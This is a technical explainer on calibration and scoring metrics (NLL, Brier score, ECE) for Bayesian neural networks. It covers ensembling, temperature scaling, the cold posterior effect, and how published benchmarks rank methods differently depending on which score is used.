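The overconfident model, with a confidence of 0.99, has a better ECE and Brier score than the underconfident model, with a confidence of 0.70, but a worse NLL. Its NLL is worse because of the 10% of predictions that are wrong. A wrong prediction with a confidence of 0.99 has a Brier score of 1.96, close to the maximum of 2, while NLL has no maximum and is 4.61 here. These errors make up 98% of the overconfident model's NLL. If its confidence were 0.98 instead of 0.99, its NLL would also be better than the underconfident model's.

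In the last row, raising the confidence from 0.99 to 0.9999 barely changes the Brier score and ECE, but NLL doubles and ends up worse than the 0.693 of a coin flip. A single wrong prediction with a confidence of exactly 1 makes NLL infinite. The Brier score doesn't jump like this because the squared distance can't grow much once the probability of the true class is close to zero.

NLL and the Brier score also differ when there are more than two classes. NLL uses only the probability of the true class, whereas the Brier score also depends on how the remaining probability is spread. Suppose one model gives the true class 0.45 and a single wrong class 0.55, while another gives the true class 0.40 and spreads the other 0.60 evenly over twelve wrong classes. The first has the better NLL (0.80 against 0.92) but the worse Brier score (0.61 against 0.39).

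The Brier score and NLL can disagree in practice. *Estimating and Evaluating Regression Predictive Uncertainty in Deep Object Detectors* (2021) compares two types of error made by probabilistic versions of DETR, a network that finds objects in images. False positives had a lower classification NLL than localisation errors but a higher Brier score. In the false positives, the detector gave a high probability to the correct category and to a few wrong ones, while in the localisation errors it spread the probability over many categories.

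The Brier score and negative log-likelihood can disagree about which of two perfectly calibrated models is better. Suppose a task has two equally common classes. Model U always has a confidence of 0.9 and is right 90% of the time. Model V is certain, and right, on 60% of the inputs and gives each class a probability of 0.5 on the other 40%.

| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
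| Model U | 0.90 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.325 |
| Model V | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.277 |

Here the Brier score and NLL disagree only about refinement. A calibrated 90% prediction has 47% of the expected loss of a coin flip under NLL but 36% under the Brier score, so the inputs on which V is certain count for more in NLL.

Bröcker showed that if two forecasters are calibrated and one is "sufficient" for the other, the sufficient one does at least as well on every strictly proper score, so the Brier score and NLL cannot rank them in opposite orders. A forecaster is sufficient for another if it could statistically reproduce the other's forecasts by adding randomness to its own. For example, a model that distinguishes three kinds of input is sufficient for one that treats two of them as the same. Without these conditions there is no such guarantee, and Bröcker expected the ranking to depend on the score.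 Approximate BNN methods are rarely exactly calibrated, and there is no reason to expect one to be sufficient for another, so it is normal for NLL and the Brier score to disagree.

### The case for each score as the primary measure

The best argument for NLL is that it scores new data with the same likelihood that defines the posterior. Its distance term is also sensitive to errors in small probabilities. If an event has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and a model forecasts 1 in 100,000, the error raises the expected NLL by about 46% and the expected Brier score by about 0.1%. The Brier score would therefore hide a hundredfold error from anyone who uses the forecasts to estimate rare failures.

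Bernardo argued in 1979 that a scientist's forecast should be judged only by the probability it gave to what happened. Under some regularity conditions, the logarithmic score is the only proper score that does this, apart from constants. Gneiting and Raftery consider Bernardo's premise debatable, and note that atmospheric scientists have argued for scores that give credit for probability placed near the true value. The Brier score doesn't give that credit either, since it treats the classes as unordered, but it does depend on the probabilities of all of them.

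The main argument against NLL is that a few test points, which may be mislabelled images, can determine it. This also makes it noisy. Deshpande and colleagues recommend putting an interval of two standard errors around each test log-likelihood and concluding that one model is better only if the intervals don't overlap. For the models with confidences of 0.70 and 0.99, on 10,000 test points, the NLL intervals are 0.441 ± 0.005 and 0.470 ± 0.028. These overlap, so the reversal in NLL could be due to chance. The Brier intervals, 0.260 ± 0.005 and 0.196 ± 0.012, are far apart.

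The Brier score is therefore the steadier choice for comparing methods, particularly those prone to extreme confidence. It also seems to separate methods more clearly than ECE when the inputs drift away from the training data. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty* (2019) tested several methods on progressively altered images and found clearer differences between them in the Brier score than in calibration error.

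For two classes, users can choose between the Brier score and NLL by considering the decisions they will make. Suppose a road crew grits a road whenever the probability of ice exceeds some threshold t, which depends on the cost of gritting relative to the cost of an accident. Gneiting and Raftery, following work by Schervish in 1989, show that a proper score is a weighted sum of the losses from wrong decisions over all thresholds. The Brier score gives every threshold the same weight. NLL gives threshold t the weight 1/(t(1 − t)), which is 4 at t = 0.5 and about 101 at t = 0.01. So NLL suits users who will act on small probabilities, and the Brier score suits those whose thresholds could lie anywhere.

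Reporting both the Brier score and negative log-likelihood (NLL) takes almost no extra work, and comparing them can help explain why methods differ. If two methods have similar Brier scores but one has a much worse NLL, that method probably made a small number of wrong predictions with extreme confidence.

### Estimating the refinement part

A raw score mixes calibration error, which is often easy to remove after training, with refinement error, which is not. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) showed how to estimate both without binning in *Rethinking Early Stopping*. They proved that refinement error is the expected score that remains after the best possible correction of the model's output. This complements the idea behind V-ECE that calibration error is the amount by which such a correction lowers the score. Both can therefore be estimated by fitting a correction on held-out data.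 The drop in score estimates calibration error, and the remaining score estimates refinement error.

For neural networks, they use temperature scaling as the correction. The 90%-accurate models in the table differ only in their temperature, so scaling would change every confidence to 0.90 and give all five models an NLL of 0.325 and a Brier score of 0.180. The reversal between the models with confidences of 0.70 and 0.99 would disappear. Temperature scaling would not change the model that always forecasts 0.5.

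The estimate of refinement error depends on the family of corrections used. Temperature scaling has a single parameter, so it can't remove every kind of miscalibration, and whatever remains counts as refinement error. A more flexible correction leaves less behind but can overfit the held-out data, which makes the refinement error look too small. Berta and colleagues prove that the right rescaling removes all the calibration error in one simple case, a linear classifier for two equally common classes with Gaussian features. In that case, the refinement error depends only on the direction of the weight vector, and rescaling changes only its length, which sets the confidence.

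They then tracked the two errors while a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, and found that the errors reached their lowest values at different times. Late in training, the network can become overconfident, for the reason Guo and colleagues gave, while its refinement may still be improving. Stopping training at the lowest validation loss is therefore a compromise between the two errors. Berta and colleagues instead stopped at the lowest validation loss after temperature scaling, and they applied temperature scaling to the final model under both stopping rules. Over ten runs each of two architectures on three image datasets, their rule generally gave a lower test NLL. On 196 tabular datasets, the benefit was clear for most of the larger ones and noisier for small or easy ones.

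A difference in raw NLL between Bayesian methods may only reflect how overconfident each network was when its training ended. *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (2020) recommends comparing log-likelihoods only after setting each method's temperature to its best value, a measure it calls the calibrated log-likelihood. In its experiments, the ranking of the methods, including which one came first, could change with the temperature. The calibrated log-likelihood roughly estimates refinement and still depends strongly on accuracy. Because it evaluates the model after temperature correction, it is the wrong measure for someone who will use the uncorrected probabilities.

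Refinement error has two parts, the grouping loss and the irreducible loss. Perez-Lebel and colleagues illustrate the grouping loss with a calibrated cancer-risk model that assigns a probability of 0.6 to a group of people, 60% of whom have cancer. The group could consist of one half in which everyone has cancer and another in which 20% do, so that 0.6 is the wrong probability for every person in it. The grouping loss measures this error, and the irreducible loss is what remains because of noise in the labels. In Brier terms, the refinement error of this group is 0.48, made up of a grouping loss of 0.32 and an irreducible loss of 0.16. The model that always forecasts 0.5 has a refinement error of 0.50, made up of a grouping loss of 0.32 and an irreducible loss of 0.18.

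Only the grouping loss shows how much a better model could gain, but it depends on the true probabilities, which are unknown. Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate a lower bound. They group predictions with similar confidence, split each group into regions using a decision tree on the network's internal features, and compare the regions' accuracy on separate data. If the model's confidence is 0.7 in two regions but it is right 80% of the time in one and 60% in the other, there is grouping loss. Their estimator corrects for chance differences between regions and for the extra variation from binning. The regions may miss some of the variation in the true probabilities, so the true loss can be larger.

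They applied it to 15 image classifiers trained on ImageNet and found little or no grouping loss on the validation images. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of the same objects, most of the networks had substantial grouping loss. One of them, ConvNeXt, had more grouping loss than calibration loss on ImageNet-R. After recalibration it was well calibrated overall, but it was still strongly overconfident on some kinds of image and underconfident on others. A language model that sorted questions by topic also had grouping loss on topics it had not seen in training, but there was no evidence of it on familiar topics.

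## How does averaging over posterior samples change each score?

On any test set, averaging the predictions of several networks gives an NLL and a Brier score at least as good as the networks' average scores. This guarantee doesn't extend to ECE, which typically gets worse if the individual networks were already well calibrated.

### The guarantee for NLL and the Brier score

Suppose M networks give the true class of one input the probabilities p_1, …, p_M. The function −ln p is convex, meaning that a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Its value at the mean of several points is therefore at most the mean of its values at those points (Jensen's inequality):

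−ln((p_1 + … + p_M) / M) ≤ (−ln p_1 − … − ln p_M) / M

The left side is the NLL of the averaged prediction on this input, and the right side is the members' average NLL. The inequality holds for every input and label, so it also holds for the whole test set.

For the Brier score, the gain has an exact size:

average Brier score of the members = Brier score of the average + spread

The spread is the mean squared distance of the networks' probability vectors from their average. The more the networks disagree, the more the average's score improves on their mean score. In the first section's example, three networks gave the class "cat" the probabilities 0.90, 0.30 and 0.75. If the photograph shows a cat, their mean NLL is 0.53 and the NLL of their average is 0.43. Their mean Brier score is 0.32, and the Brier score of their average is 0.21. The difference, which is 0.12 when calculated before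 rounding, is the spread.

The guarantee compares the average only with a typical member. The best member can still score better, as the first network does on that photograph with an NLL of 0.11. The average can also score worse than an ordinary trained network, because networks drawn at random from the posterior can be much worse than one optimised by training.

### Averaging calibrated models makes them underconfident

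The proof doesn't carry over to ECE, which compares groups of predictions with similar confidence, because averaging rearranges those groups.

Suppose two classes are equally common, and two models each give one of the classes a probability of 0.8 and are right 80% of the time. Both models are perfectly calibrated, and their errors are independent given the true class. They are both right on 64% of inputs and both wrong on 4%, so they agree on 68%. When they agree, their average also has a confidence of 0.8, but it is right 94% of the time (64 out of 68). When they disagree, the average gives each class a probability of 0.5.

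| | Each model | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Mean confidence | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.096 |
| Brier score | 0.320 | 0.262 |
| of which calibration | 0 | 0.027 |
| of which refinement | 0.320 | 0.235 |
| NLL | 0.500 | 0.429 |
| of which calibration | 0 | 0.055 |
| of which refinement | 0.500 | 0.374 |

Averaging two models separates the inputs on which they agree from those on which they don't, which neither model can do alone. This lowers refinement error by more than averaging raises calibration error. The calibration error arises because agreement between two independent models is stronger evidence than one model's prediction, but when both predict 0.8, their mean is still 0.8.

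*Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* (Wu and Gales, 2021) gives a general reason for the underconfidence. The average prediction cannot be more confident than its members are on average, because each member gives its own top class at least as much probability as it gives the average's top class. If the members are calibrated, their mean confidence equals their accuracy, so an average prediction that is more accurate than they are must be underconfident overall, with accuracy above its mean confidence.

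How far the average moves depends on how much the members disagree. For two classes, Rahaman and Thiery (2020) subtract the mean of p(1 − p) from the Brier score of one class, where p is the forecast for that class (*Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*). The difference is zero for a calibrated model and negative for a mostly underconfident one. Averaging lowers the Brier score by the spread and raises this mean by the same amount, so the difference falls by twice the spread. In the example it falls from 0 to −0.058. *Towards Reliable Uncertainty Quantification via Deep Ensembles in Multi-output Regression Task* (2023) derives the corresponding inequality for regression.

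Averaging earned its reputation for improving calibration because ordinary networks are usually overconfident, so a loss of confidence helps them. Rahaman and Thiery showed both cases with networks trained on the full CIFAR-100 dataset:

| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single networks | 0.708 | 0.098 | 0.411 | 1.17 |
| Their average | 0.784 | 0.059 | 0.308 | 0.782 |
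| Single networks after temperature scaling | 0.708 | 0.021 | 0.396 | 1.07 |
| Average of the scaled networks | 0.784 | 0.132 | 0.331 | 0.859 |
| Average first, then temperature scaling | 0.784 | 0.034 | 0.303 | 0.770 |

Averaging the calibrated networks raised ECE from 0.021 to 0.132 but improved the Brier score and NLL, so averaging would look seriously harmful if judged by ECE alone. The average of the calibrated networks also had worse scores than the average of the uncalibrated ones, so the individual networks' overconfidence helped the average.

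They found the same pattern in methods with a Bayesian interpretation. Mixup is a form of data augmentation that blends pairs of images and their labels, and it tends to make networks less confident. With mixup, averaging raised the ECE on CIFAR-100 from 0.033 to 0.055 for SWAG and from 0.049 to 0.091 for dropout.

If the prior and likelihood are correct, these two effects balance. The true weights are then distributed like another posterior draw, so a single draw is overconfident about labels that a different network generated. Averaging removes exactly this overconfidence, on average over the problems that the prior describes. On real data the balance can fail. Izmailov and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10 the HMC average was underconfident, as were the averages from the approximate methods they tested, while a single network trained with SGD was very overconfident. They suggest that nearly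 every network in an HMC run may be overconfident on its own. For some test images, their chain moved between networks that gave the true class a probability near 1 and networks that gave it a probability near 0.

### How the scores move from one sample to many

If the members are independent draws from the same distribution over weights, the expected Brier score of an average of M draws is

Brier(M) = Brier(∞) + V / M

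where V is the spread of the whole distribution. Two draws bring half of the possible gain and ten bring 90%. The two-model example, extended to more models with independent errors, behaves as follows:

| Models averaged | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.320 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.096 | 0.262 | 0.429 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.253 | 0.228 | 0.400 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.300 | 0.216 | 0.392 |
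| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.320 | 0.205 | 0.386 |

With unlimited models, the average is always right and always has a confidence of 0.68. Real networks share many of their errors, so the changes are smaller. With networks trained on a small part of CIFAR-10, Rahaman and Thiery measured a Brier score of 0.464 for one network, 0.440 for four, 0.435 for eight and 0.432 for fifteen. The formula fits these numbers well, since the first two values imply 0.436 for eight networks and 0.434 for fifteen. ECE rose from 0.073 for one network to 0.139 for fifteen.

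If the members are overconfident, ECE first falls as the ensemble size M grows, and it can rise again once the average becomes underconfident. A very low ECE at one ensemble size may therefore mean only that the drop in confidence from averaging happens to offset the members' overconfidence.

The term V/M also affects comparisons between methods, because it is larger for a method whose samples differ more. Suppose one method has a limiting Brier score of 0.200 and a V of 0.10, and another has 0.210 and 0.02. With five samples each, they score 0.220 and 0.214, so the second appears better, but above eight samples the first scores better. A comparison can't be interpreted without the number of samples, and even equal numbers can be misleading if they are small. Successive samples from one chain also resemble each other, so averaging them lowers the score less than averaging the same number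 of independent draws.

*Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* proposes a common unit for such comparisons, the deep ensemble equivalent, which is the number of independently trained networks whose averaged predictions match the method's log-likelihood when both use their best softmax temperature. Dropout, variational inference and a Laplace approximation needed dozens of samples to match an ensemble of only a few networks. SWAG did better but also levelled off. The paper attributes this to these methods staying near one solution, whereas independent training runs reach different ones.

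Snapshot ensembles and a cyclical version of SGLD, which both visit several solutions in one long training run, came closer to deep ensembles. Snapshot ensembles usually beat cyclical SGLD but used three times as much training per sample, so the training budget needs reporting as well as the number of samples.

### Softmax temperature as a control

Two different quantities are called temperature in this literature. Temperature scaling fits the softmax temperature τ. Applying τ to finished predictions raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales, so values below 1 make the prediction more confident.

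In the two-model example, a temperature of τ = 0.5 fully recalibrates the average. It squares the odds, so 4 to 1 becomes 16 to 1 (a probability of 0.94), while a prediction of 0.5 stays the same. ECE drops to 0, the Brier score to 0.235 and NLL to 0.374. Temperature scaling each model before averaging would not help, because each is already calibrated and its best temperature is 1.

The CIFAR-100 results show that the order of averaging and temperature fitting matters for real networks too. Rahaman and Thiery therefore recommend averaging first and then fitting one temperature to the average, which they call pool-then-calibrate. Wu and Gales reached the same conclusion with four architectures on CIFAR-100. The best temperature for an ensemble was consistently lower than the best temperature for its members.

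Their results also show that the score used to choose the temperature matters. They chose it by minimising ECE on validation images, which lowered the test ECE of an ensemble of DenseNet-100 networks from 0.025 to 0.018 but raised its NLL from 0.670 to 0.685. Rahaman and Thiery instead minimised NLL, which, unlike ECE, accounts for refinement.

The calibrated log-likelihood controls for temperature by scoring each method at its best softmax temperature. *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* reports that, on ImageNet, running each member of a deep ensemble on a randomly cropped or flipped copy of the test image made the log-likelihood worse before temperature scaling and better after it. Scaling also made the differences between ordinary networks and several Bayesian methods much smaller, and in most cases an ordinary residual network then matched variational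 inference, Laplace and dropout.

The CIFAR datasets have no separate validation set, so the paper fits the temperature on a random half of the test set and scores the other half. It then swaps the halves and averages the scores over five such splits.

In their 2026 review, Gillis and Trappenberg describe deep ensembles as the de facto gold standard for uncertainty estimates, but add that their apparent advantage narrows once the individual members are calibrated. In the CIFAR-100 table, the advantage in NLL falls from 0.39 (1.17 against 0.782) to 0.30 (1.07 against 0.770), so most of it remains.

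A softmax temperature can improve every score and still move a prediction further from the exact Bayesian one. If the two-model average were the exact prediction, scaling it with τ = 0.5 would move it by 0.096 in total variation distance.

### Posterior temperature

The posterior temperature T changes which networks go into the average. It raises the whole posterior to the power 1/T:

p_T(w|D) ∝ (p(D|w) p(w))^(1/T)

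A temperature of T = 1 gives the ordinary posterior. A value below 1 gives a cold posterior, which is more concentrated around the best-fitting weights. As T approaches zero, only the highest peaks remain. Setting T = 0.1 has the same effect as counting every training example ten times and dividing the variance of a Gaussian prior by ten. Some methods apply the temperature to the likelihood alone. In variational inference, this reduces the weight of the term that keeps the approximation close to the prior, and published methods have used weights between 1/2 and 1/100,000.

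Cooling the posterior makes the sampled networks more alike, which reduces the underconfidence that comes from averaging their predictions. Unlike applying a softmax temperature to the average, cooling can change the predicted class. It also changes the distribution that HMC samples from, so a run at T = 0.1 is not a reference for the posterior at T = 1.

### The dispute over cold posteriors

If the model is right and the inference accurate, T = 1 should be expected to predict at least as well as any other temperature. In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) found that lower temperatures predicted better. They used a stochastic-gradient sampler on a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 and on a text network trained to classify IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. At T = 1, the average of the sampled networks did worse than one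 network trained with SGD. On CIFAR-10, temperatures below 0.1 improved accuracy and NLL, and even at T = 0.0001 the average beat the single network. For the reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. Cooling also improved the Brier score and ECE. They called this the cold posterior effect, and questioned the value of more accurate approximations to a posterior that predicts badly.

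The worse results at T = 1 could come from the inference, the likelihood or the prior. One possibility was that the networks sampled at T = 1 differed too much for a small number M of them to give a good average. Wenzel and colleagues fitted a curve in 1/M to the NLL of their CIFAR-10 averages and extrapolated it to infinitely many samples. The estimate for T = 1 was 0.341, still worse than the NLL of cold posteriors (T < 1). They also compared their sampler with HMC on networks with ten units per layer and data drawn from the model itself. The two agreed closely, and T = 1 was best for both.

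They suspected that the Gaussian prior caused the effect, because networks drawn at random from it tended to assign almost every CIFAR-10 image to the same few classes, which is an implausible assumption to make before seeing any data. Changing the prior's variance did not remove the effect.

Izmailov and colleagues then tested the effect with HMC, running the same kind of text network on the IMDB reviews at several temperatures with a fixed prior variance of 1/40. T = 1 gave the best accuracy and log-likelihood, while colder posteriors gave a slightly better ECE. At T = 1, HMC also beat a single SGD network and a deep ensemble on all three measures. (The paper gives the size of this ensemble as 10 networks in one place and 50 in another.) Cooling might improve ECE slightly because the average at T = 1 is a little underconfident, but the paper shows that underconfidence for CIFAR-10 and not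 for the reviews.

They attributed the image result to data augmentation. When they turned augmentation off in the earlier study's code, the cold posterior effect disappeared, while batch normalisation made little difference. They argued that augmentation increases the amount of data the network sees, so the posterior should be narrower than the usual formula makes it, and that lowering the temperature makes up the difference.

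Augmentation can't explain the original IMDB result, because Wenzel and colleagues' text network already had a clean likelihood. The two IMDB experiments differed in the sampler and in the prior, whose variance was 1 in the first and 1/40 in the second. Either difference could matter, and the published comparison doesn't separate their effects.

A related explanation is that labels in image datasets may be less noisy than the standard classification likelihood assumes, because people filter and clean the data. Each label is then stronger evidence than the likelihood implies, and a lower temperature corrects for this. Sommer and Rügamer attribute much of the cold posterior effect to augmentation and the choice of likelihood together. But augmentation is probably not the full explanation. Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026), in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian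 Neural Networks*, cite work by Nabarro and others from 2022 in which the effect persisted even when the model handled augmentation in a principled way.

The approximation alone can also produce a cold posterior effect, even with a correct model and no augmentation. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (Odgers, Riegler and colleagues, 2026) proves this for linear regression. For example, a model might have two weights, each with a prior variance of 1, and a noise variance of 1, with five training inputs at (1, 1) and five at (−1, −1). The data determine the sum of the two weights well but give no information about their difference, and mean-field inference must treat the weights as independent.

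| | Exact posterior | Mean-field | Mean-field at T = 0.52 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the prediction at (1, 1) | 0.095 | 0.182 | 0.095 |
| Variance of the prediction at (1, −1) | 2.000 | 0.182 | 0.095 |

For inputs like the training data, mean-field inference gives almost twice the correct variance. Here the temperature multiplies the mean-field variances by T, so T = 0.52 makes the predictions for these inputs exact. For unfamiliar inputs, the variance is already far too small, and cooling shrinks it further. Odgers and colleagues prove that for linear regression with this kind of prior, the expected mean-field variance over the training inputs is never below the exact one. In such a case, a colder approximation scores better on familiar test data because it is closer to the exact posterior at T = 1.

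The experiments of Cheng and colleagues fit this account. They trained networks on three image datasets without augmentation, with temperatures from 1 down to 10⁻⁷ and four families of prior. The inference method mattered much more than the prior family, which made little difference. Two forms of mean-field inference showed a pronounced cold posterior effect, Laplace gave mixed results, and ensembles whose members repel each other during training were much less sensitive to temperature. Cheng and colleagues did not run HMC, so the experiments don't show whether cooling brought the predictions closer to the exact ones. The Laplace approximation did well on NLL and considerably worse on ECE across the datasets. This may be partly because they chose the learning rate and batch size by validation accuracy, which can favour settings that classify well but estimate uncertainty badly.

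## Where have published comparisons ranked methods differently by different scores?

Comparisons of approximate BNNs often rank methods differently depending on the score. These papers usually report ECE, NLL and accuracy, and most of the disagreements are between ECE and one of the other two.

Izmailov and colleagues compared HMC with four methods that need less computation, using the same residual network for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and a text network for the IMDB reviews. For the image datasets, they averaged 720 HMC samples, 900 SGLD samples, 50 draws from a mean-field posterior and an ensemble of 50 SGD networks, with a single SGD network as a baseline. HMC had the best accuracy and NLL on all three datasets. On ECE, the single network was worst, the other methods were close together, and mean-field variational inference was particularly well calibrated on CIFAR-100. On ECE alone, HMC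 would have had little or no advantage over mean-field inference.

The same paper contains a smaller reversal between two priors for the IMDB network. With 80 samples from one HMC chain per prior, a mixture of two Gaussians gave a better ECE than a single Gaussian (0.025 against 0.029) but a worse NLL (0.317 against 0.311). Gaps this small may be due to chance.

### Larger ensembles with better NLL and worse ECE

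The clearest reversals come from ensembles. In *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025) asked whether replacing each network in a deep ensemble with a small approximate posterior centred near that network improves the ensemble. They trained 30 networks for each combination of dataset and architecture, and fitted several approximations to each trained network. These included a last-layer Laplace approximation, a version of it refined by a normalizing flow (a learned transformation that turns a Gaussian into a more flexible distribution), and SWAG. They also trained networks with dropout.

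On CIFAR-100, with one network per method, three different methods win on the three scores:

| One network | Accuracy | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.736 | 1.022 | 0.066 |
| SWAG | 0.744 | 0.960 | 0.020 |
| Dropout | 0.733 | 0.942 | 0.018 |
| Laplace with flow | 0.735 | 0.995 | 0.013 |

The order changes again as the ensembles grow:

| Networks | Deep ensemble: NLL | Deep ensemble: ECE | Laplace with flow: NLL | Laplace with flow: ECE |
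|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.022 | 0.066 | 0.995 | 0.013 |
| 2 | 0.885 | 0.019 | 0.896 | 0.054 |
| 5 | 0.799 | 0.034 | 0.836 | 0.086 |
| 10 | 0.770 | 0.044 | 0.816 | 0.097 |
| 20 | 0.755 | 0.049 | 0.805 | 0.103 |

NLL improves with every increase in ensemble size for both methods. The ECE of the ordinary ensemble falls at first and then rises, as is usual when the members are overconfident. The Laplace networks start out nearly calibrated, so their ECE gets worse from the second network on. Choosing by ECE would therefore favor one Laplace network over twenty, even though its accuracy is lower (0.735 against 0.791).

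With 20 networks, the two kinds of ensemble have almost the same accuracy (0.792 and 0.791), so much of the remaining difference in NLL is probably due to underconfidence. Jordahn and colleagues also suggest this explanation, because they had tuned each approximation separately on validation data, which is a form of calibration, and an average of calibrated models tends to be underconfident. They also shrank the covariance of the SWAG and last-layer Laplace posteriors on the two CIFAR datasets, which makes the sampled networks more alike. In all cases but one, some amount of shrinking improved NLL. Drawing more samples did not help, since NLL had levelled off by 200 samples.

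Across all the datasets, the approximations usually beat ordinary networks with one or two networks, but with ten or more, ordinary deep ensembles usually had the best NLL and ECE. Ensembles of approximate posteriors were still slightly better than ordinary ensembles at out-of-distribution detection, which uses the model's uncertainty to tell unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones.

Seligmann and colleagues ran a similar comparison on CIFAR-10, with a residual network and nine methods. The table shows the six that they also tested as ensembles. Two of these, Bayes by Backprop (the method of Blundell and colleagues) and iVON, both use mean-field variational inference but optimise the Gaussian differently. A negative signed ECE means overconfidence.

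| Method | Signed ECE, one model | ECE, one model | ECE, ensemble | NLL, one model | NLL, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | −0.045 | 0.045 | 0.010 | 0.296 | 0.174 |
| Last-layer Laplace | −0.040 | 0.040 | 0.012 | 0.282 | 0.174 |
| Bayes by Backprop | −0.046 | 0.046 | 0.018 | 0.387 | 0.228 |
| Dropout | +0.007 | 0.008 | 0.031 | 0.216 | 0.186 |
| iVON | +0.024 | 0.025 | 0.077 | 0.464 | 0.388 |
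| SWAG | +0.042 | 0.042 | 0.099 | 0.250 | 0.258 |

Ensembling improved accuracy for all six methods in this table, and NLL for all but SWAG. It improved ECE for the three methods whose single models were overconfident and worsened it for the three whose single models were underconfident.

In the SWAG row, the ensemble has a worse NLL than the single models. Averaging the members' predictions can't give a worse NLL than the members' mean NLL, so the members must have done worse than the single SWAG models in the table. One possible reason is that every method used 50 weight samples for its predictions, so an ensemble may have had to divide them among its members.

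### Data from new places and people

Seligmann and colleagues ran their main experiments on WILDS, a collection of datasets whose test data differ from the training data in realistic ways. For most of the classification tasks, they fine-tuned networks pretrained on large general datasets. They concluded that ensembles of Bayesian approximations are typically less confident than single approximations but not automatically better calibrated.

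Amazon-WILDS asks a language model to predict the star rating of a product review, and the test reviews come from people who wrote none of the training reviews. Some of the results are:

| Amazon-WILDS | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.655 | 0.067 | 0.815 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 0.695 | 0.154 | 0.898 |
| Ensemble of Bayes by Backprop | 0.709 | 0.105 | 0.748 |
| Ensemble of dropout networks | 0.660 | 0.012 | 0.780 |

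Bayes by Backprop, applied here only to the last layers, was four percentage points more accurate than ordinary training, but it was much more overconfident and had a worse NLL. After ensembling, it had the best accuracy and NLL of all the methods, but its ECE was nearly nine times that of the dropout ensemble. The size of the accuracy gap suggests that its advantage is in refinement. Correcting its confidence would probably widen its lead in NLL, if the correction still fits the new reviewers.

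A model that has learned almost nothing can also have a low ECE. The task in RxRx1 is to use microscope images of cells to identify which of 1,139 genetic treatments the cells received, and the test images come from new experimental batches.

| RxRx1 | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.083 | 0.262 | 7.197 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.122 | 0.071 | 5.677 |
| Last-layer iVON | 0.003 | 0.009 | 7.213 |
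| Equal probability for every treatment | 0.001 | about 0 | 7.038 |

The last row is calculated from ln 1,139 = 7.038 and assumes that the treatments are about equally common. iVON is a real-data example of the calibrated but useless forecaster described earlier. Its ECE was one-eighth that of the deep ensemble, but it classified only 3 images in 1,000 correctly.

The RxRx1 results also show that two models with almost the same NLL can differ greatly in accuracy. The ordinary network was right about 28 times as often as iVON, but its confident errors cancelled its whole advantage in refinement. Both models had a worse NLL than a forecast that ignores the image.

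On CivilComments, a dataset of online comments that a model must label as toxic or not, the ranking of SWAG and ordinary training depended on which comments were scored. Seligmann and colleagues scored each method on all comments and on the demographic group for which it was least accurate. On all comments, SWAG had a worse ECE (0.152 against 0.012) and NLL (0.396 against 0.207) than ordinary training. On the worst group, it had a better ECE (0.197 against 0.353) and NLL (0.872 against 1.455). SWAG was underconfident on the comments as a whole and overconfident on the worst group, so no single softmax temperature could correct both errors.

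### Better accuracy with worse probabilities

Fine-tuning a language model often makes it more accurate and gives it a worse NLL. Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, built a benchmark for Bayesian versions of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that freezes a model's weights and trains only small matrices added to them. The Bayesian versions put a distribution over those small matrices and average over samples from it. Before they compared any Bayesian methods, they measured what ordinary LoRA training does to accuracy and NLL:

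| Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | NLL before | NLL after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit Logic | 0.387 | 0.842 | 2.007 | 0.294 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.912 | 0.918 | 0.947 | 0.833 |
| Winogrande (small) | 0.511 | 0.760 | 1.656 | 2.614 |
| SLAKE | 0.789 | 0.892 | 0.778 | 0.980 |
| MathVerse | 0.502 | 0.513 | 1.749 | 4.757 |

On the last three datasets, accuracy rose but NLL got worse. Winogrande is a two-choice test of common sense, where a coin flip has an NLL of 0.693. The fine-tuned model answered 76% of the questions correctly, but its NLL was nearly four times that of a coin flip. If nearly all of that loss comes from the 24% it got wrong, the average NLL on those questions is about 10.9, which corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 50,000 for the correct answer.

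Temperature scaling corrects this kind of overconfidence, so Samplawski and colleagues included it as a baseline. They tested it on OpenBookQA, a question-answering dataset that earlier work had used to show the benefits of Bayesian LoRA. At several model sizes, an ordinary fine-tuned model with temperature scaling was competitive with two leading Bayesian methods on every uncertainty measure. Accuracies were similar, which the researchers attribute to the base model's existing knowledge. On such a dataset, a better ECE or NLL mostly reflects a better overall level of confidence, which temperature scaling can provide by fitting a single number.

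The Bayesian methods did better in an active-learning experiment, where they used their uncertainty to choose training examples. Each method started with 10 labelled examples, then repeatedly chose 10 more to be labelled and was retrained from scratch. All the Bayesian methods except Laplace reached a better NLL than ordinary fine-tuning. The ranking also differed from the standard test's. BLoB, a variational method that leads on the standard test, did about as well as dropout, while ScalaBL, which learns a distribution over only a few numbers per layer, did especially well.

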